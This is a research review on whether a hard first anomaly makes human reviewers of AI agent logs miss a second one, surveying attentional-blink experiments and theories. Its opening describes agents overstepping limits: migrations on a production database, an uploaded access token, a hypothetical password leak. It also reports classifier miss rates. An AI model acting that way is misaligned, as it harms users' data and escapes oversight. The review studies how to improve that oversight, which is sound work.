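# Whether a difficult first anomaly makes human reviewers of AI agent actions miss a second, and how to order the logs

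## Reviewing agent actions and the attentional blink

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by acting on a computer, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its action log records each action as a separate entry. People who oversee agents read these logs to find the few entries that are wrong or dangerous, and sometimes they miss one. Psychologists have known since 1987 that people who spot one target in a fast stream of items often fail to notice another that appears a fraction of a second later. They call this the attentional blink. A difficult entry in a log might likewise make a reviewer miss a plain one after it.

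Suppose a reviewer is reading the log of one run, meaning one agent's attempt at one task, and reaches a command that changes the structure of a table of customer records. The database's address doesn't show whether it is a test copy or the live system. The reviewer compares the address with earlier entries, works out after a minute or two that the database is live, and marks the entry for report. Four entries later, the agent posts a file of passwords to a public file-sharing site. The reviewer reads this entry without noticing the problem, even though it is easy to judge.

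Very similar actions have happened in separate incidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's programming agent, describes attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database and the upload of an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, among other examples. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, which is hard to catch because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving. An agent may also mistake a shared resource for a test copy. A reviewer who sees such a command has to reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do, which takes effort.

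An anomaly is an action that a careful reviewer should stop or report. In laboratory terms, the database command is the first target (T1), the leaked file is the second target (T2), and the distance between them, in time or in items, is the lag. The reviewer might have missed the leaked file even without the database command before it, and much of the experimental design described below is meant to rule that out.

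### Four forms of review

Whether anything like the blink could happen to a reviewer depends on how quickly entries arrive and how long each one stays visible, both of which vary widely among the common forms of review.

During a run, an agent may stop before an action and show an approval prompt, which stays on the screen until the user answers. Claude Code does this by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many bad actions get through, since most of the actions an agent proposes may well be harmless.

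A reviewer can also read the log page by page after the run is over. Twenty or thirty entries may be in view at once, and the reviewer can linger on one, skip ahead or go back. This kind of review is self-paced because the reviewer decides when the next item appears. Reviewers often have a queue of logs, so a hard entry at the end of one run may come just before the first entry of the next.

A live console shows the agent's actions as they happen and scrolls by itself, so the agent's speed determines how long each line stays visible. In a 40-line window, an agent that prints five lines a second leaves each one visible for eight seconds. If it suddenly prints 400 lines in a second, each is visible for a tenth of a second.

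Finally, an agent that clicks and types in a graphical interface can leave a screen recording, which a reviewer may play at several times normal speed. Each picture replaces the last in the same place. If the agent acts once every two seconds and the reviewer plays the recording at twenty times speed, ten actions go by each second. The reviewer can pause or rewind, but has to notice something first.

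### The standard experiment

Ten items a second is also the usual rate in blink experiments, which use rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), where items appear one after another in the same place. Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013), in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, ran a typical version online with 52 people.

Each trial begins with a small cross in the middle of a grey square, which shows the participant where to look. After half a second, black letters start to appear there one at a time, each for 100 milliseconds. After seven to fifteen black letters, a single white letter appears, which is the first target. Eight more black letters follow, and on half the trials one of these is an X, the second target. When the stream ends, the participant presses the key for the white letter and then presses 1 or 0 to report whether there was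 an X. The X can appear in any of the eight positions after the white letter, so the lag between the two targets varies from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

The experimenters then exclude every trial on which the participant got the white letter wrong, and calculate second-target accuracy from the rest. When a participant fails to report the first target, there is no good evidence that it occupied their attention. The rule also means that a blink is a drop in second-target accuracy caused by successfully processing the first target, so a reviewer who misses two anomalies in a row is not showing a blink.

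With trials scored this way, Crump and colleagues' participants were right about the second target 43% of the time at lag 1, when it came immediately after the first, but only 23% of the time at lag 2. Accuracy then climbed steadily to 78% at lag 8. The dip is the attentional blink, which Janson and Kranczioch's (2011) review, *Good vibrations, bad vibrations*, places at 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first target. *Target Cueing Provides Support for Target- and Resource-Based Models* extends the window to 600 milliseconds. People still catch the second target on some trials within this window.

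The better result at lag 1 is called lag-1 sparing. People can notice a second target that immediately follows the first, even when they would miss one that came 100 or 200 milliseconds later. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention simply shuts off when a target arrives and returns later.

Two other features of the procedure matter for the comparison with logs. One is the control condition, in which participants see the same streams but may ignore the first target. Janson and Kranczioch note that participants then do very well on the second target, so it is visible at that speed, and the misses come from having to attend to the first. The other is masking, the loss of an item because another replaces it before the viewer has fully processed it. Every letter in an RSVP stream masks the one before. Giesbrecht and Di Lollo found in 1998 that people detect the second target almost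 perfectly when nothing follows it.

### Who found it

Two groups reported the effect in 1987. Broadbent and Broadbent (1987), in *From detection to identification*, showed members of the public in Oxford lists of twelve words, one every 80 milliseconds, and asked them to write down the two words in capitals. Participants reported the first word correctly about half the time. They reported the second on 35% of trials when it came directly after the first, and on 14 to 16% when it came 160 to 320 milliseconds later. Much of the advantage of adjacent words came from trials on which people got the first word wrong. On those trials they reported the second 58% of the time, compared with 19% when they got the first right. The Broadbents suggested that whichever word the mind encodes first gains an advantage over its neighbour.

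Performance had not recovered by 320 milliseconds, so the Broadbents considered whether people might be unable to hold one word in memory while looking for another. If so, the interference should last however far apart the words were. They tested this with longer lists at a slower rate, and by 720 milliseconds the impairment was no longer statistically detectable. The interference therefore came from identifying the first word rather than holding it in memory.

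The Broadbents' last experiment is closer to log review because some of its targets stood out only by their meaning. Participants looked for animal names among other words, all in the same type. They identified the animal 65% of the time when it was the only target. When another animal had appeared two words earlier, they identified the second 22% of the time if they had reported the first, and 51% of the time if they had missed it. The Broadbents could not statistically distinguish the 51% from no impairment. The effect therefore does not depend on a visual flag, which matters for log review because a dangerous command rarely looks different from the others.

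In *Dynamics of Automatic and Controlled Visual Attention*, Weichselgartner and Sperling (1987) ran more than 10,000 trials with three observers, whereas Broadbent and Broadbent averaged over many people. Digits appeared at about ten a second, one of them brighter than the rest or with a square around it, and the observer tried to recall that digit and the ones after it. The recalled digits fell into two clusters, one from the first 100 milliseconds after the mark and another from 300 to 400 milliseconds after it, with a gap between them. They concluded that a quick automatic process catches the marked digit and perhaps its neighbour, while a slower, effortful one picks up the later digits. When the square was dimmer but still clearly visible, the later cluster came about 100 milliseconds later.

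Raymond, Shapiro and Arnell named the attentional blink in 1992. The letter task described above follows their second experiment, which had ten participants and showed a letter about every 90 milliseconds. In the control condition, people looked only for the X and detected it 91% of the time on average, regardless of its position. When they also had to name the white letter, detection was about 80% at lag 1, fell to just below 50% at lag 3, and returned to 100% by lag 8. Earlier studies had used more complicated stimuli or tasks, which made it hard to rule out a purely sensory explanation. This experiment used the same letters in both conditions and changed only the instructions.

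Ten people is a small sample, and the 1992 figures have turned out somewhat flattering. Grassi, Crotti and colleagues (2020), in *Two replications of Raymond, Shapiro, and Arnell (1992), The Attentional Blink*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could, first in Padua and then in Liverpool. These are the percentages of Xs that the 98 people in the Padua analysis detected:

| Lag | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
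|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for the X only | 79 | 75 | 74 | 74 | 75 | 75 | 73 | 71 |
| Naming the white letter as well | 51 | 33 | 33 | 43 | 57 | 66 | 70 | 70 |

The blink is clear and, measured against the control condition, about as large as in 1992. It comes roughly one letter earlier, and the sparing at lag 1 is weaker. The 29 people in Liverpool produced nearly the same curve. Accuracy did not return to 100% at lag 8, and masking may be part of the reason. In the original streams, an X at lag 8 was probably the last letter shown, whereas Grassi and colleagues always showed at least two more letters after it.

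### Hits, misses and false alarms

All these percentages are hit rates, and a hit rate can fall for two different reasons. Suppose a review queue holds 200 entries, 20 of them anomalies, and a reviewer flags 16 of the anomalies and 18 of the 180 harmless entries. The 16 are hits, the four unflagged anomalies are misses, and the 18 are false alarms, so the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

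In the next queue, which has the same mix of entries, the reviewer catches only 10 of the 20 anomalies. The anomalies may have become harder to tell from ordinary entries, or the reviewer may see them as well as before but have become more reluctant to flag anything. A reluctant reviewer would also flag fewer harmless entries, so the number of false alarms helps distinguish the two explanations.

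In signal detection theory, each entry looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, and these levels of suspicion form one bell curve for harmless entries and another of the same width for anomalies. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The response criterion is how suspicious an entry has to look before the reviewer flags it, measured here from the centre of the harmless curve. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion below it, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is −z(F).

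| | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 180) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First queue | 16 | 18 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Second queue, reviewer more reluctant | 10 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Second queue, anomalies harder to tell apart | 10 | 18 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last two rows have the same number of misses but call for different remedies. A reviewer who is reluctant to flag actions may need different instructions, or less blame for false alarms. Automated review also involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms. Anthropic built a classifier to replace approval prompts, with a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. The filter alone missed 6.6% of a small set of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a second, more careful stage to re-examine flagged actions reduced needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

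The blink looks like a loss of sensitivity. In the Padua experiment, when no X appeared, people wrongly reported one on 9% of trials in the control condition and on about 13% when they also had to name the white letter. If they had only become more reluctant to report an X, these false alarms should have decreased. A rough calculation from the group averages gives a sensitivity at lag 3 of about 2.0 in the control condition and 0.7 with both tasks, the latter recovering to about 1.7 by lag 8. Testing whether hard log entries make reviewers miss later anomalies likewise requires counting false alarms as well as misses.

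None of these experiments used an agent's log, and their first targets were mostly easy, such as a white letter or a word in capitals. But the reviewer in the opening case spent a minute or more on a database command. Does a hard first item cause people to miss a second, as one might expect if they can't start on the second until they have finished with the first? If so, would reordering the entries or displaying them differently prevent those misses?

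## Why a hard first target might prolong the blink

Most explanations of the blink imply that a harder first target should make it worse. On the delay-of-processing account, the mind can fully process only one target at a time, so the second has to wait, and another item may replace it before it is processed. On the attentional-capacity account, both targets draw on one limited supply of attention, and a hard first target uses its share for longer. Either account could explain why a reviewer who has just puzzled over a database command misses a leaked file. The accounts differ on what happens to the second target in the meantime, and experimenters have used those differences to test them.

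### The two-stage model

Chun and Potter (1995), in *A 2-Stage Model for Multiple-Target Detection in Rapid Serial Visual Presentation*, gave the delay account its best-known form. In Stage 1, the mind recognises almost every item in the stream, even at ten a second, well enough to pick out possible targets, for example by their colour or because they are letters among digits. The memory of each item is still fragile at this point. To report an item at the end of the trial, a person must process it in Stage 2, which stores it in a more durable form. Stage 2 is slow and handles items one after another. A second target that arrives while the first still occupies Stage 2 has to wait in Stage 1, where it can fade or be overwritten by a later item.

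A hard first target keeps Stage 2 busy for longer, which lengthens the wait and gives later items more time to do damage.

Chun and Potter explain lag-1 sparing by proposing that Stage 2 closes gradually, over a little more than 100 milliseconds after the first target enters. A second target that comes directly after the first can sometimes enter with it, and the mind then processes the two together. Without this gradual closing, lag-1 sparing would be hard to reconcile with the model, because a second target at lag 1 should have the longest wait.

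Giesbrecht and Di Lollo (1998), in *Beyond the Attentional Blink*, asked what destroys the second target while it waits to be processed. They had 24 students identify two letters in a stream of digits and varied what happened to the second letter. In one block of trials, it was the last item shown. In another, a single digit followed it a tenth of a second later. In a third, a digit appeared on top of the letter at the same time, and nothing followed.

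A single digit shown after the letter produced as deep a blink as a whole stream of digits. A digit on top of the letter made it harder to read and led to many mistakes, but the usual dip at 200 to 300 milliseconds did not appear. This result rules out the objection that the blink was absent without a mask only because near-perfect scores left no room for it to show.

Another 30 students saw the second letter under a patch of random dots, and they did equally well whether or not there had been a first target. The blink came back when a digit followed the dotted letter. In a third experiment, the dots alone caused a blink if they arrived 50 to 200 milliseconds after the letter, although a digit caused a larger one.

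Giesbrecht and Di Lollo concluded that a waiting target is lost mainly because the next item overwrites it. If the target faded on its own, people should have missed it at short lags whatever came next. They did notice slight dips in accuracy in several conditions where nothing followed the letter, but none was statistically significant, and all were tiny compared with the blink.

Giesbrecht and Di Lollo also added a holding buffer between the model's stages. Earlier experiments had shown that a second target people couldn't report still made it easier for them to identify a related word that followed, so overwriting can't remove every trace of the target. In the revised model, the mind works out much of an item's meaning in Stage 1 and passes the result to the buffer, where it stays until Stage 2 is free or the next item replaces it. This fits the finding that people who get the second target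 wrong often report the item just after it instead.

### The central bottleneck

The two-stage model describes how people identify things on a screen. In *The Demonstration of Short-Term Consolidation*, Jolicœur and Dell'Acqua (1998) tested whether the same limit affects a task that doesn't involve vision. Eleven people saw one or three letters for a quarter of a second, followed by a mask, and had to remember them. Between 350 and 1,350 milliseconds after the letters appeared, they heard a tone and had to press one of two keys as fast as possible to show whether it was high or low. Then they typed the letters.

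By the time of the earliest tone, the letters had been on the screen long enough for anyone to recognise them. Even so, people responded more slowly to early tones than to late ones. Having to remember three letters instead of one added 110 milliseconds to the response time at the shortest lag, but an average of only 21 milliseconds over the three longest lags.

Jolicœur and Dell'Acqua inferred that putting something into short-term memory, which they call short-term consolidation, is a separate step from recognising it. Consolidation takes longer when there is more to store, and it needs the same central mechanisms that people use to choose a response. Psychologists already knew that these mechanisms cause the psychological refractory period, the slowing of the second of two quick responses when the signals for them come close together.

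In this experiment, people still identified the tone, but they did so later. A bottleneck need not cause misses if the second item is still available when people can process it.

Jolicoeur (1998), in *Modulation of the attentional blink by on-line response selection*, tested the idea on the blink itself. The first target was a red H or S in a stream of white letters, and the second was an X or a Y. One group named the red letter at the end of the trial, and another pressed a key for it immediately. When the second target appeared within 400 milliseconds of the red letter, the red letter's presence reduced accuracy on the second target by an average of 17 percentage points in the group that responded at the end and 23 in the group that responded immediately. When 22 other people did both versions, the reductions were 14 and 19 points.

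The red letter was equally easy to see in both versions. The only difference was that people in the speeded version had to choose a key while the stream was still running. Jolicoeur argues that several operations can delay processing of the second target: storing the first one, choosing a response to it, retrieving something from long-term memory, mentally rotating an object, and probably switching between tasks. On this account, the two-stage model is a special case in which only storing the first target causes the delay.

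This wider version is more relevant to log review. A database command is easy to read, but recalling what the agent was allowed to do and deciding whether to report the command are harder. Those steps would occupy Jolicoeur's bottleneck but not the two-stage model's.

### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a harder first target can cause more misses when targets queue for processing. Suppose the trace of a waiting target lasts 100 milliseconds before the next item overwrites it. A person then misses the second target whenever the first takes longer to process than the lag between them plus 100 milliseconds. Suppose also that an easy first target takes 200 to 500 milliseconds to process and a hard one takes 300 to 700, with all times in each range equally likely.

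At a lag of 300 milliseconds, the person has to finish with the first target within 400. An easy target overruns in the top 100 milliseconds of its 300-millisecond range, so the person misses the second target 33% of the time. A hard target overruns in the top 300 milliseconds of its 400-millisecond range, which gives 75%. The same arithmetic at other lags gives these percentages of second targets missed:

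| Lag (milliseconds) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy first target | 100 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard first target | 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

A hard first target makes people miss the second more often and prolongs the blink. It ends within 400 milliseconds of an easy first target and within 600 of a hard one. When the targets are five seconds apart, people don't miss the second in either case, because they are no longer working on the first.

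The figures at 100 milliseconds are wrong for real people because the example leaves out the gradual closing of Stage 2. The example still shows why the item after the second target matters. If nothing overwrote the second target and its trace lasted 600 milliseconds instead of 100, there would be no misses at any of these lags. If the first target took a minute to process, anything that appeared and vanished during that minute could be missed, but log entries often stay on the screen.

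### Competing for attention

The attentional-capacity account began with Duncan, Ward and Shapiro (1994), *Direct measurement of attentional dwell time in human vision*, which measured how long identifying one object interferes with identifying a second. People saw two objects a short interval apart, in different places and each followed by its own mask, without a stream of distractors. The first object interfered with the second for several hundred milliseconds. This was about ten times longer than expected if attention were a spotlight that jumps between objects every few dozen milliseconds, as many psychologists had thought.

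Duncan and colleagues call this period the attentional dwell time. They see attention as a sustained state during which an object becomes available to guide behavior. In a fuller 1996 account, they proposed that objects compete for a limited capacity to process visual information. The competition takes several hundred milliseconds to settle, and more capacity for one object leaves less for the others. When people had to report two objects from the first display instead of one, they did worse on the object that came later.

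On this view, processing of the second target can begin at once, before the first is finished, but with too little attention to succeed. A hard first target would take a larger share of attention or hold it for longer, so the blink should grow with difficulty, as it should if targets were queued and processed one at a time.

### Telling the accounts apart

Since both accounts predict more misses after a hard first target, confirming that prediction would not show which is right. Other changes to the experiment separate them better:

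| Account | Harder first target | Nothing follows the second target | First target is seen, second is heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of processing, with a central bottleneck | Longer blink | Little or no blink, at most a delay | Interference remains |
| Attentional capacity, limited within vision | Longer blink | Blink should remain | Little or no interference |

Giesbrecht and Di Lollo's results favour the delay account on the middle comparison. If people miss the second target for lack of attention, it is unclear why removing the item after it should help them see it. A defender of dwell time could reply that an unmasked target stays visible long enough for attention to become available. That is reasonable, but it amounts to saying, as the delay account does, that the target survives a delay as long as nothing replaces it.

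One capacity account, the interference model that Shapiro, Raymond and Arnell proposed in 1994, avoids this problem. In this model, both targets and the item after each of them enter visual short-term memory and compete there, so the item after the second target matters. But the model also implies that an item shown at the same moment as the second target should do more harm than one shown afterwards, because it should enter memory even more easily. Giesbrecht and Di Lollo found that the later item did more harm.

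The evidence is less consistent when the two tasks involve different senses. Jolicœur and Dell'Acqua found that remembering letters can slow a response to a tone, which a limit within vision can't explain. However, Duncan, Martens and Ward concluded in 1997 that attentional capacity is restricted within each sense but not between them. Their view could still be right about perception if the slow responses to the tones came from a later step, such as choosing a key. There may well be more than one limit, and Jolicœur accepts that the data don't rule this out.

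Jolicoeur also found that the blink was deeper and longer on trials where people responded slowly to the red letter than on trials where they responded quickly. This is evidence against the idea that people divide a fixed pool of attention between the two targets. If they did, a quick first response would mean that the first target had received a large share, leaving less for the second, and quick responses should go with more misses.

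Jolicoeur's results count against the possibility that people simply had less attention available on slow trials. If they did, they should do worse on the second target at every lag, but accuracy on slow and fast trials was about the same at long lags. They should also name the red letter less accurately when they are slow, but the fastest quarter of responses was the least accurate, at 91.5%, compared with about 95% to 96% for the rest.

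This is evidence against a pool of attention in which a larger share simply produces a faster response. It is much weaker evidence against the dwell-time account. If the first target keeps its share of attention until the person has finished with it, it keeps that share longest on slow trials, so those trials should have the larger blink.

Making the second target harder is another way to distinguish between the accounts. If both targets draw on one pool, a low pool should impair detection of a hard second target more than an easy one. In *Word Frequency and the Attentional Blink*, Wierda, Taatgen and colleagues (2013) had twenty students look for two German words in a stream of meaningless letter strings, at 150 milliseconds each. Overall, the students identified common words more often than rare ones. But when the second word came two positions after the first, common words lost part of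 that advantage, so the blink was smaller for the harder words. A second experiment found the same pattern.

Wierda and colleagues attribute this to timing. A rare word takes longer to retrieve from memory, and the delay may carry it past the period in which the first word is being stored. The effect is modest and doesn't mean that rare words were easier to catch, but it is hard to square with a shared pool. It also shows that difficulty can delay processing, and that delay may help a second target even while the difficulty hurts in other ways.

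### Accounts in which difficulty plays no part

In two other theories, the first target only triggers a process, which then continues by itself. Spalek, Lagroix and Di Lollo (2021), in *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink*, say these are the only existing theories in which the blink does not depend on how long the first target takes to process. As their title suggests, they think the evidence favours these two theories, but other results conflict with that view.

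Olivers and Meeter proposed the boost and bounce theory in 2008. When the mind detects something that looks like a target, it briefly strengthens the incoming signal. This boost takes time to build up, so it also strengthens the next item. If that item is a distractor, the mind suppresses whatever comes after it, including the second target. The blink is therefore a response to the distractor after the first target. If the next item is another target, the mind doesn't suppress what follows, which explains lag-1 sparing.

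In support of this idea, people can often report several targets in a row as long as no distractor comes between them. This is hard to explain with a strict queue, because the third target arrives while the first should still be occupying Stage 2. *Target Cueing Provides Support for Target- and Resource-Based Models* describes a later computational version of the two-stage model that addresses this. In it, each target sets off a 150-millisecond burst of attention, and successive targets renew the burst so that later ones can still get through.

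Nieuwenhuis, Gilzenrat and colleagues published the locus coeruleus account of the blink in 2005. The locus coeruleus is a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that releases norepinephrine, which helps other parts of the brain process an important stimulus. The first target triggers about 200 milliseconds of activity in these cells. As Spalek and colleagues summarise the theory, the cells then enter a refractory period of up to 400 or 500 milliseconds, in which they can't respond in the same way. A second target that arrives during this period doesn't get this help, but one that arrives directly after the first still benefits from the original release.

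Neither theory implies that the blink lasts longer when the first target is hard. If the same mechanisms governed log review, a database command that took a minute to judge would not cause a longer blink than one the reviewer recognised at a glance. Any extra misses after the harder command would need another explanation.

In two of the theories that attribute the blink to distractors, a harder first target should still prolong it, so they don't belong in this group. In the temporary-loss-of-control model, a distractor disrupts the mental filter that a person has set up for targets, and the person can't restore it until they finish processing the first target. In the threaded-cognition model, which Wierda and colleagues used for their word experiment, a distractor triggers a mechanism that blocks new items while the mind stores the first target.

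### Which stage of processing suffers

A person who fails to report a second target may have missed it entirely, or may have noticed it without being able to tell what it was. Halder, Raya and Sridharan (2025), in *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink*, designed an experiment to separate these failures. Their 24 participants watched streams of crossed-line patterns in which the targets were patches of parallel stripes. A third of trials had no second target. After each stream, participants judged the tilt of the first patch and then said whether the second was tilted clockwise, tilted counterclockwise or absent, so a participant who chose the wrong tilt had at least noticed a patch.

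At lags of 100 and 300 milliseconds, participants were 9 percentage points less accurate at detecting the second patch than at 700 and 900 milliseconds, and 13.5 points less accurate at identifying its tilt. Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.94 for detection and 0.61 for tilt. Halder and colleagues found no reliable change in the response criterion, which agrees with the rough calculation from the Padua data.

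The researchers also recorded electrical activity on the scalps of 18 participants. An early visual response to the second target, roughly the first sign that the brain has registered it, showed no reliable change during the blink. Two later responses were weaker, and their strength correlated with how well people detected the target. How well they judged its tilt correlated instead with how closely activity at the front and back of the left side of the head was synchronised.

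These results place the failure after the earliest stage of vision, as both the delay and capacity accounts do. They don't distinguish between the two accounts, and Halder and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of the first target. Chun and Potter describe Stage 1 as detection, but the loss of detection doesn't contradict their account. Participants answered at the end of the trial, so a patch that they had briefly registered and then lost would count as undetected. The behavioural results are also less clear than the brain recordings on whether detection and identification fail separately. People with a large loss in one tended to have a large loss in the other, but the correlation was too uncertain to settle the question.

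The two-stage model also assumes that the mind recognises the second target before losing it. Zivony, Shanny and Lamy (2018) tested this in *Perceptual Processing is Not Spared During the Attentional Blink*. They showed people coloured digits and asked one group to report the second target's colour and another to report which digit it was. Both groups were right about half the time when the second target came 700 milliseconds after the first, but at 300 milliseconds accuracy fell to 39% for colour and 28% for the digit. If a later item had replaced a fully recognised target, accuracy should have fallen equally for both features. Zivony and colleagues infer that the blink also interferes with recognition, particularly of features that take longer to work out. They found the same difference between reporting a word's colour and reporting whether it named an animal, a plant or an object.

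Some brain-recording experiments have found that people's processing of a word's meaning stays intact during the blink, while others have found it reduced or absent. Zivony and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the first task may explain the difference. They cite work by Giesbrecht, Sy and Elliott, in which the brain's response to the second word's meaning was intact after an easy first task and weaker after a hard one. A hard first target may therefore make people understand the second one less well, as well as making them less likely to store it. For someone reading commands, the poorer understanding could be the more serious problem, because an action's danger usually lies in its meaning.

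## Does first-target difficulty change the blink?

Some experiments found a larger blink after a harder first target, some found no change, and a few found a larger blink after an easier one. The results differ partly because researchers measure the blink differently, and partly because they make targets hard in very different ways. Spalek and colleagues argue that the larger blinks are an artefact of a scale that stops at 100%, but they accept that people generally do worse on the second target after a hard first one, whatever the lag.

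### Magnitude and level

Blink magnitude is how much second-target accuracy changes with lag, and overall level is average accuracy across lags. Suppose one person identifies the second target 30% of the time at a lag of 300 milliseconds and 90% of the time at 700, while another identifies it 60% of the time at both lags. Both average 60%, but only the first person has a blink.

Researchers usually estimate the size of the blink as the highest accuracy minus the lowest, often leaving out lag 1 because of sparing. Several older studies instead measured the area between the accuracy curve and the 100% line. That area grows when the curve gets steeper, but also when the whole curve moves down, so a person who scored 60% at every lag would seem to have a large blink.

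The result of a much-cited experiment, the fourth in Chun and Potter's 1995 paper, reverses depending on how the blink is measured. People looked for two letters, and the item after the first was either a digit or a keyboard symbol. A digit looks more like a letter, so it made the first letter harder to identify. Chun and Potter concluded that the harder letter caused a larger blink, and measured by area it did (209 after the hard letter, 160 after the easy one). But when Spalek and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest points of the same curves, the blink was 18 percentage points after the hard letter and 20 after the easy one. The two curves had nearly the same shape, but the curve for the hard letter was lower.

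Under the delay-of-processing account, a harder first target should lower accuracy on the second mainly when the second follows soon after, and not at all once the person has finished processing the first. If accuracy is instead ten points lower at every lag, something else may be responsible.

Spalek and colleagues made the same estimate from the published graphs of other experiments, by Shapiro, Raymond and Arnell (1994), Raymond, Shapiro and Arnell (1995), Seiffert and Di Lollo (1997) and Visser (2007). The last two columns give the blink in percentage points:

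| Experiment | What made the first target harder | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chun and Potter | A digit after it instead of a symbol | 20 | 18 |
| Seiffert and Di Lollo, first | A digit after it instead of a blank | 14 | 9 |
| Seiffert and Di Lollo, third | Two letters instead of one | 32 | 23 |
| Raymond and colleagues, second | The letter S after it instead of random dots | 41 | 66 |
| Raymond and colleagues, third | The next item in the same place instead of beside it | 39 | 64 |
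| Shapiro and colleagues | One of 25 possible letters instead of one of three | 41 | 50 |
| Visser | Four other letters alongside it instead of none | 9 | 53 |

Among studies that varied difficulty by changing the item after the first target, some found an effect on the blink and others didn't, so the type of difficulty can't fully explain the disagreement. The comparison by Shapiro and colleagues is also weaker than it looks because, as Wierda and colleagues point out, it used two groups of ten people and took the data for the hard condition from an earlier study with a slightly different procedure.

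Comparisons across whole experiments are no more consistent. Grandison, Ghirardelli and Egeth found in 1997 that the blink was larger in experiments with harder first targets, with a correlation of 0.89 across only five experiments. In the seven experiments in Shapiro and colleagues' 1994 paper, the blink was, if anything, smaller when the first target was harder. Spalek and colleagues cite this trend as support for their view, although the paper measured the blink by area, a method they reject elsewhere.

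### Targets that are hard to see

One way to make a target harder is to show it more briefly or faintly. McLaughlin, Shore and Klein (2001) showed two targets and their masks without a stream of distractors, and varied the first target's duration randomly among three values. People were less accurate on the first target when it was brief, but the blink didn't change.

Ward, Duncan and Shapiro (1997), in *Effects of similarity, difficulty, and nontarget presentation on the time course*, used a similarly simple display. People judged the size of a letter or an outlined box, then looked for an X. Here too, a harder first target reduced accuracy on that target but did not enlarge the blink.

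Shore, McLaughlin and Klein then repeated the exposure experiment with each duration in a separate block of trials, so that people knew how long the first target would stay. This time the blink was smaller when the first target stayed longer. In 2004, Christmann and Leuthold also found a smaller blink when they made the first target stand out more from the background, again in separate blocks. Shore and colleagues suggest that people who expect a hard first target set aside more attention for it in advance, and so have less for the second. If they are right, the larger blink came from preparing for a hard target, and an unexpectedly hard one need not cause it.

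Expecting a difficult first target may also make an easy one cause a blink. Makarov and Gorbunova (2020), in *Target-Target Perceptual Similarity Within the Attentional Blink*, describe an experiment in which a fairly easy first target caused a blink when it looked like a harder one. People may have prepared for the harder target because they couldn't tell at a glance which they were seeing.

Chua's 2005 results contradict Christmann and Leuthold's. In a stream of items, a first target with higher contrast caused a larger blink, even though it was easier to see. Chua proposed that a conspicuous target captures attention, which people then can't redirect to the second target in time.

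Nielsen and Andersen tested whether the first target's difficulty changes the blink in *The Attentional Blink is Modulated by First Target Contrast* (2011). They showed 18 people two dark letters, one after the other in different places, for ten milliseconds each. They adjusted the first letter's contrast for each person so that the easier version was named correctly about 20 percentage points more often than the harder one. When a pattern of dots followed the first letter, the letter's difficulty did not reliably affect the blink, but when nothing followed it, the easier letter caused a larger blink.

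That difference appeared at only one of the five lags, 200 milliseconds. Nielsen and Andersen warned in an earlier poster on the same experiment, *T1 difficulty modulates the attentional blink only when T1 is unmasked* (2010), that their conclusion rested on "a single significant data point".

In a follow-up experiment in their 2011 paper, Nielsen and Andersen added visual noise to the letters so that they could raise the first letter's contrast while keeping it about as hard to read. People did worse on the second letter after a high-contrast first letter. Nielsen and Andersen describe this as a larger blink, but the effect didn't vary reliably with lag, so it is better described as lower accuracy overall. The high-contrast first letter was also slightly easier to name, at 80% correct against 76%.

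A conspicuous first target can interfere more with detection of the second than a faint one does, even when it is easier to identify. A first target's difficulty is separate from how strongly it attracts attention, but experiments that vary contrast change both.

### Targets that are hard to judge

In log review, the difficulty is usually in judging an entry rather than reading it. The closest laboratory comparison is a first target that people can see clearly but that takes effort to process. For these targets, more of the evidence suggests that difficulty makes the blink larger.

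Wierda and colleagues review several experiments that varied the difficulty of the first target. In one, people had to report a string of the digits 0 to 4 as the first target. The blink was minimal when the digits were in order and larger when they were shuffled. The comparison is flawed because people only had to recognise the ordered string but had to take in every digit of the shuffled one. In another experiment, by Martens and colleagues, some letters appeared as the first target more often than others, and the rarer letters caused a larger blink.

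Burt, Howard and Falconer found a smaller blink when the first of two target words was common and the second was always of medium frequency. Wierda and colleagues also varied the first word's frequency in the experiment with German words described earlier. A rare first word made the students more likely to miss the second, much more so at lags 1 and 2 than at lag 7. A rare second word had the opposite effect on the blink, so total difficulty alone can't predict it.

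Drew and colleagues' five 2014 experiments are the most informative of those Spalek and colleagues list as finding a larger blink, because they show when difficulty matters. People memorised between one and sixteen pictures of objects. They then watched a stream of numbers that contained one object, decided whether they had memorised it, and identified a red number that came later. Checking an object against sixteen pictures takes longer than against one.

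In the first experiment, people gave both answers after the stream had ended. The blink was strong, but the number of memorised objects did not affect it. Drew and colleagues suspected that people were keeping the object in mind and checking it against the set after they had finished with the red number.

In the second experiment, people had to press a key as soon as they recognised an object they had memorised. Their response time rose from 462 milliseconds when they had memorised one object to 572 when they had memorised sixteen, and the researchers reported that the blink also grew with the number of objects memorised. The evidence from this experiment is weaker than it appears, because the published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, not the 0.004 printed beside it.

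The third experiment is more convincing. People again answered at the end, but a colourful pattern appeared immediately before and after the object, so they had less chance to delay processing it. The blink clearly grew with the size of the set. It also grew in two other experiments, in which people searched for objects among other objects or letters among other letters and had to respond quickly.

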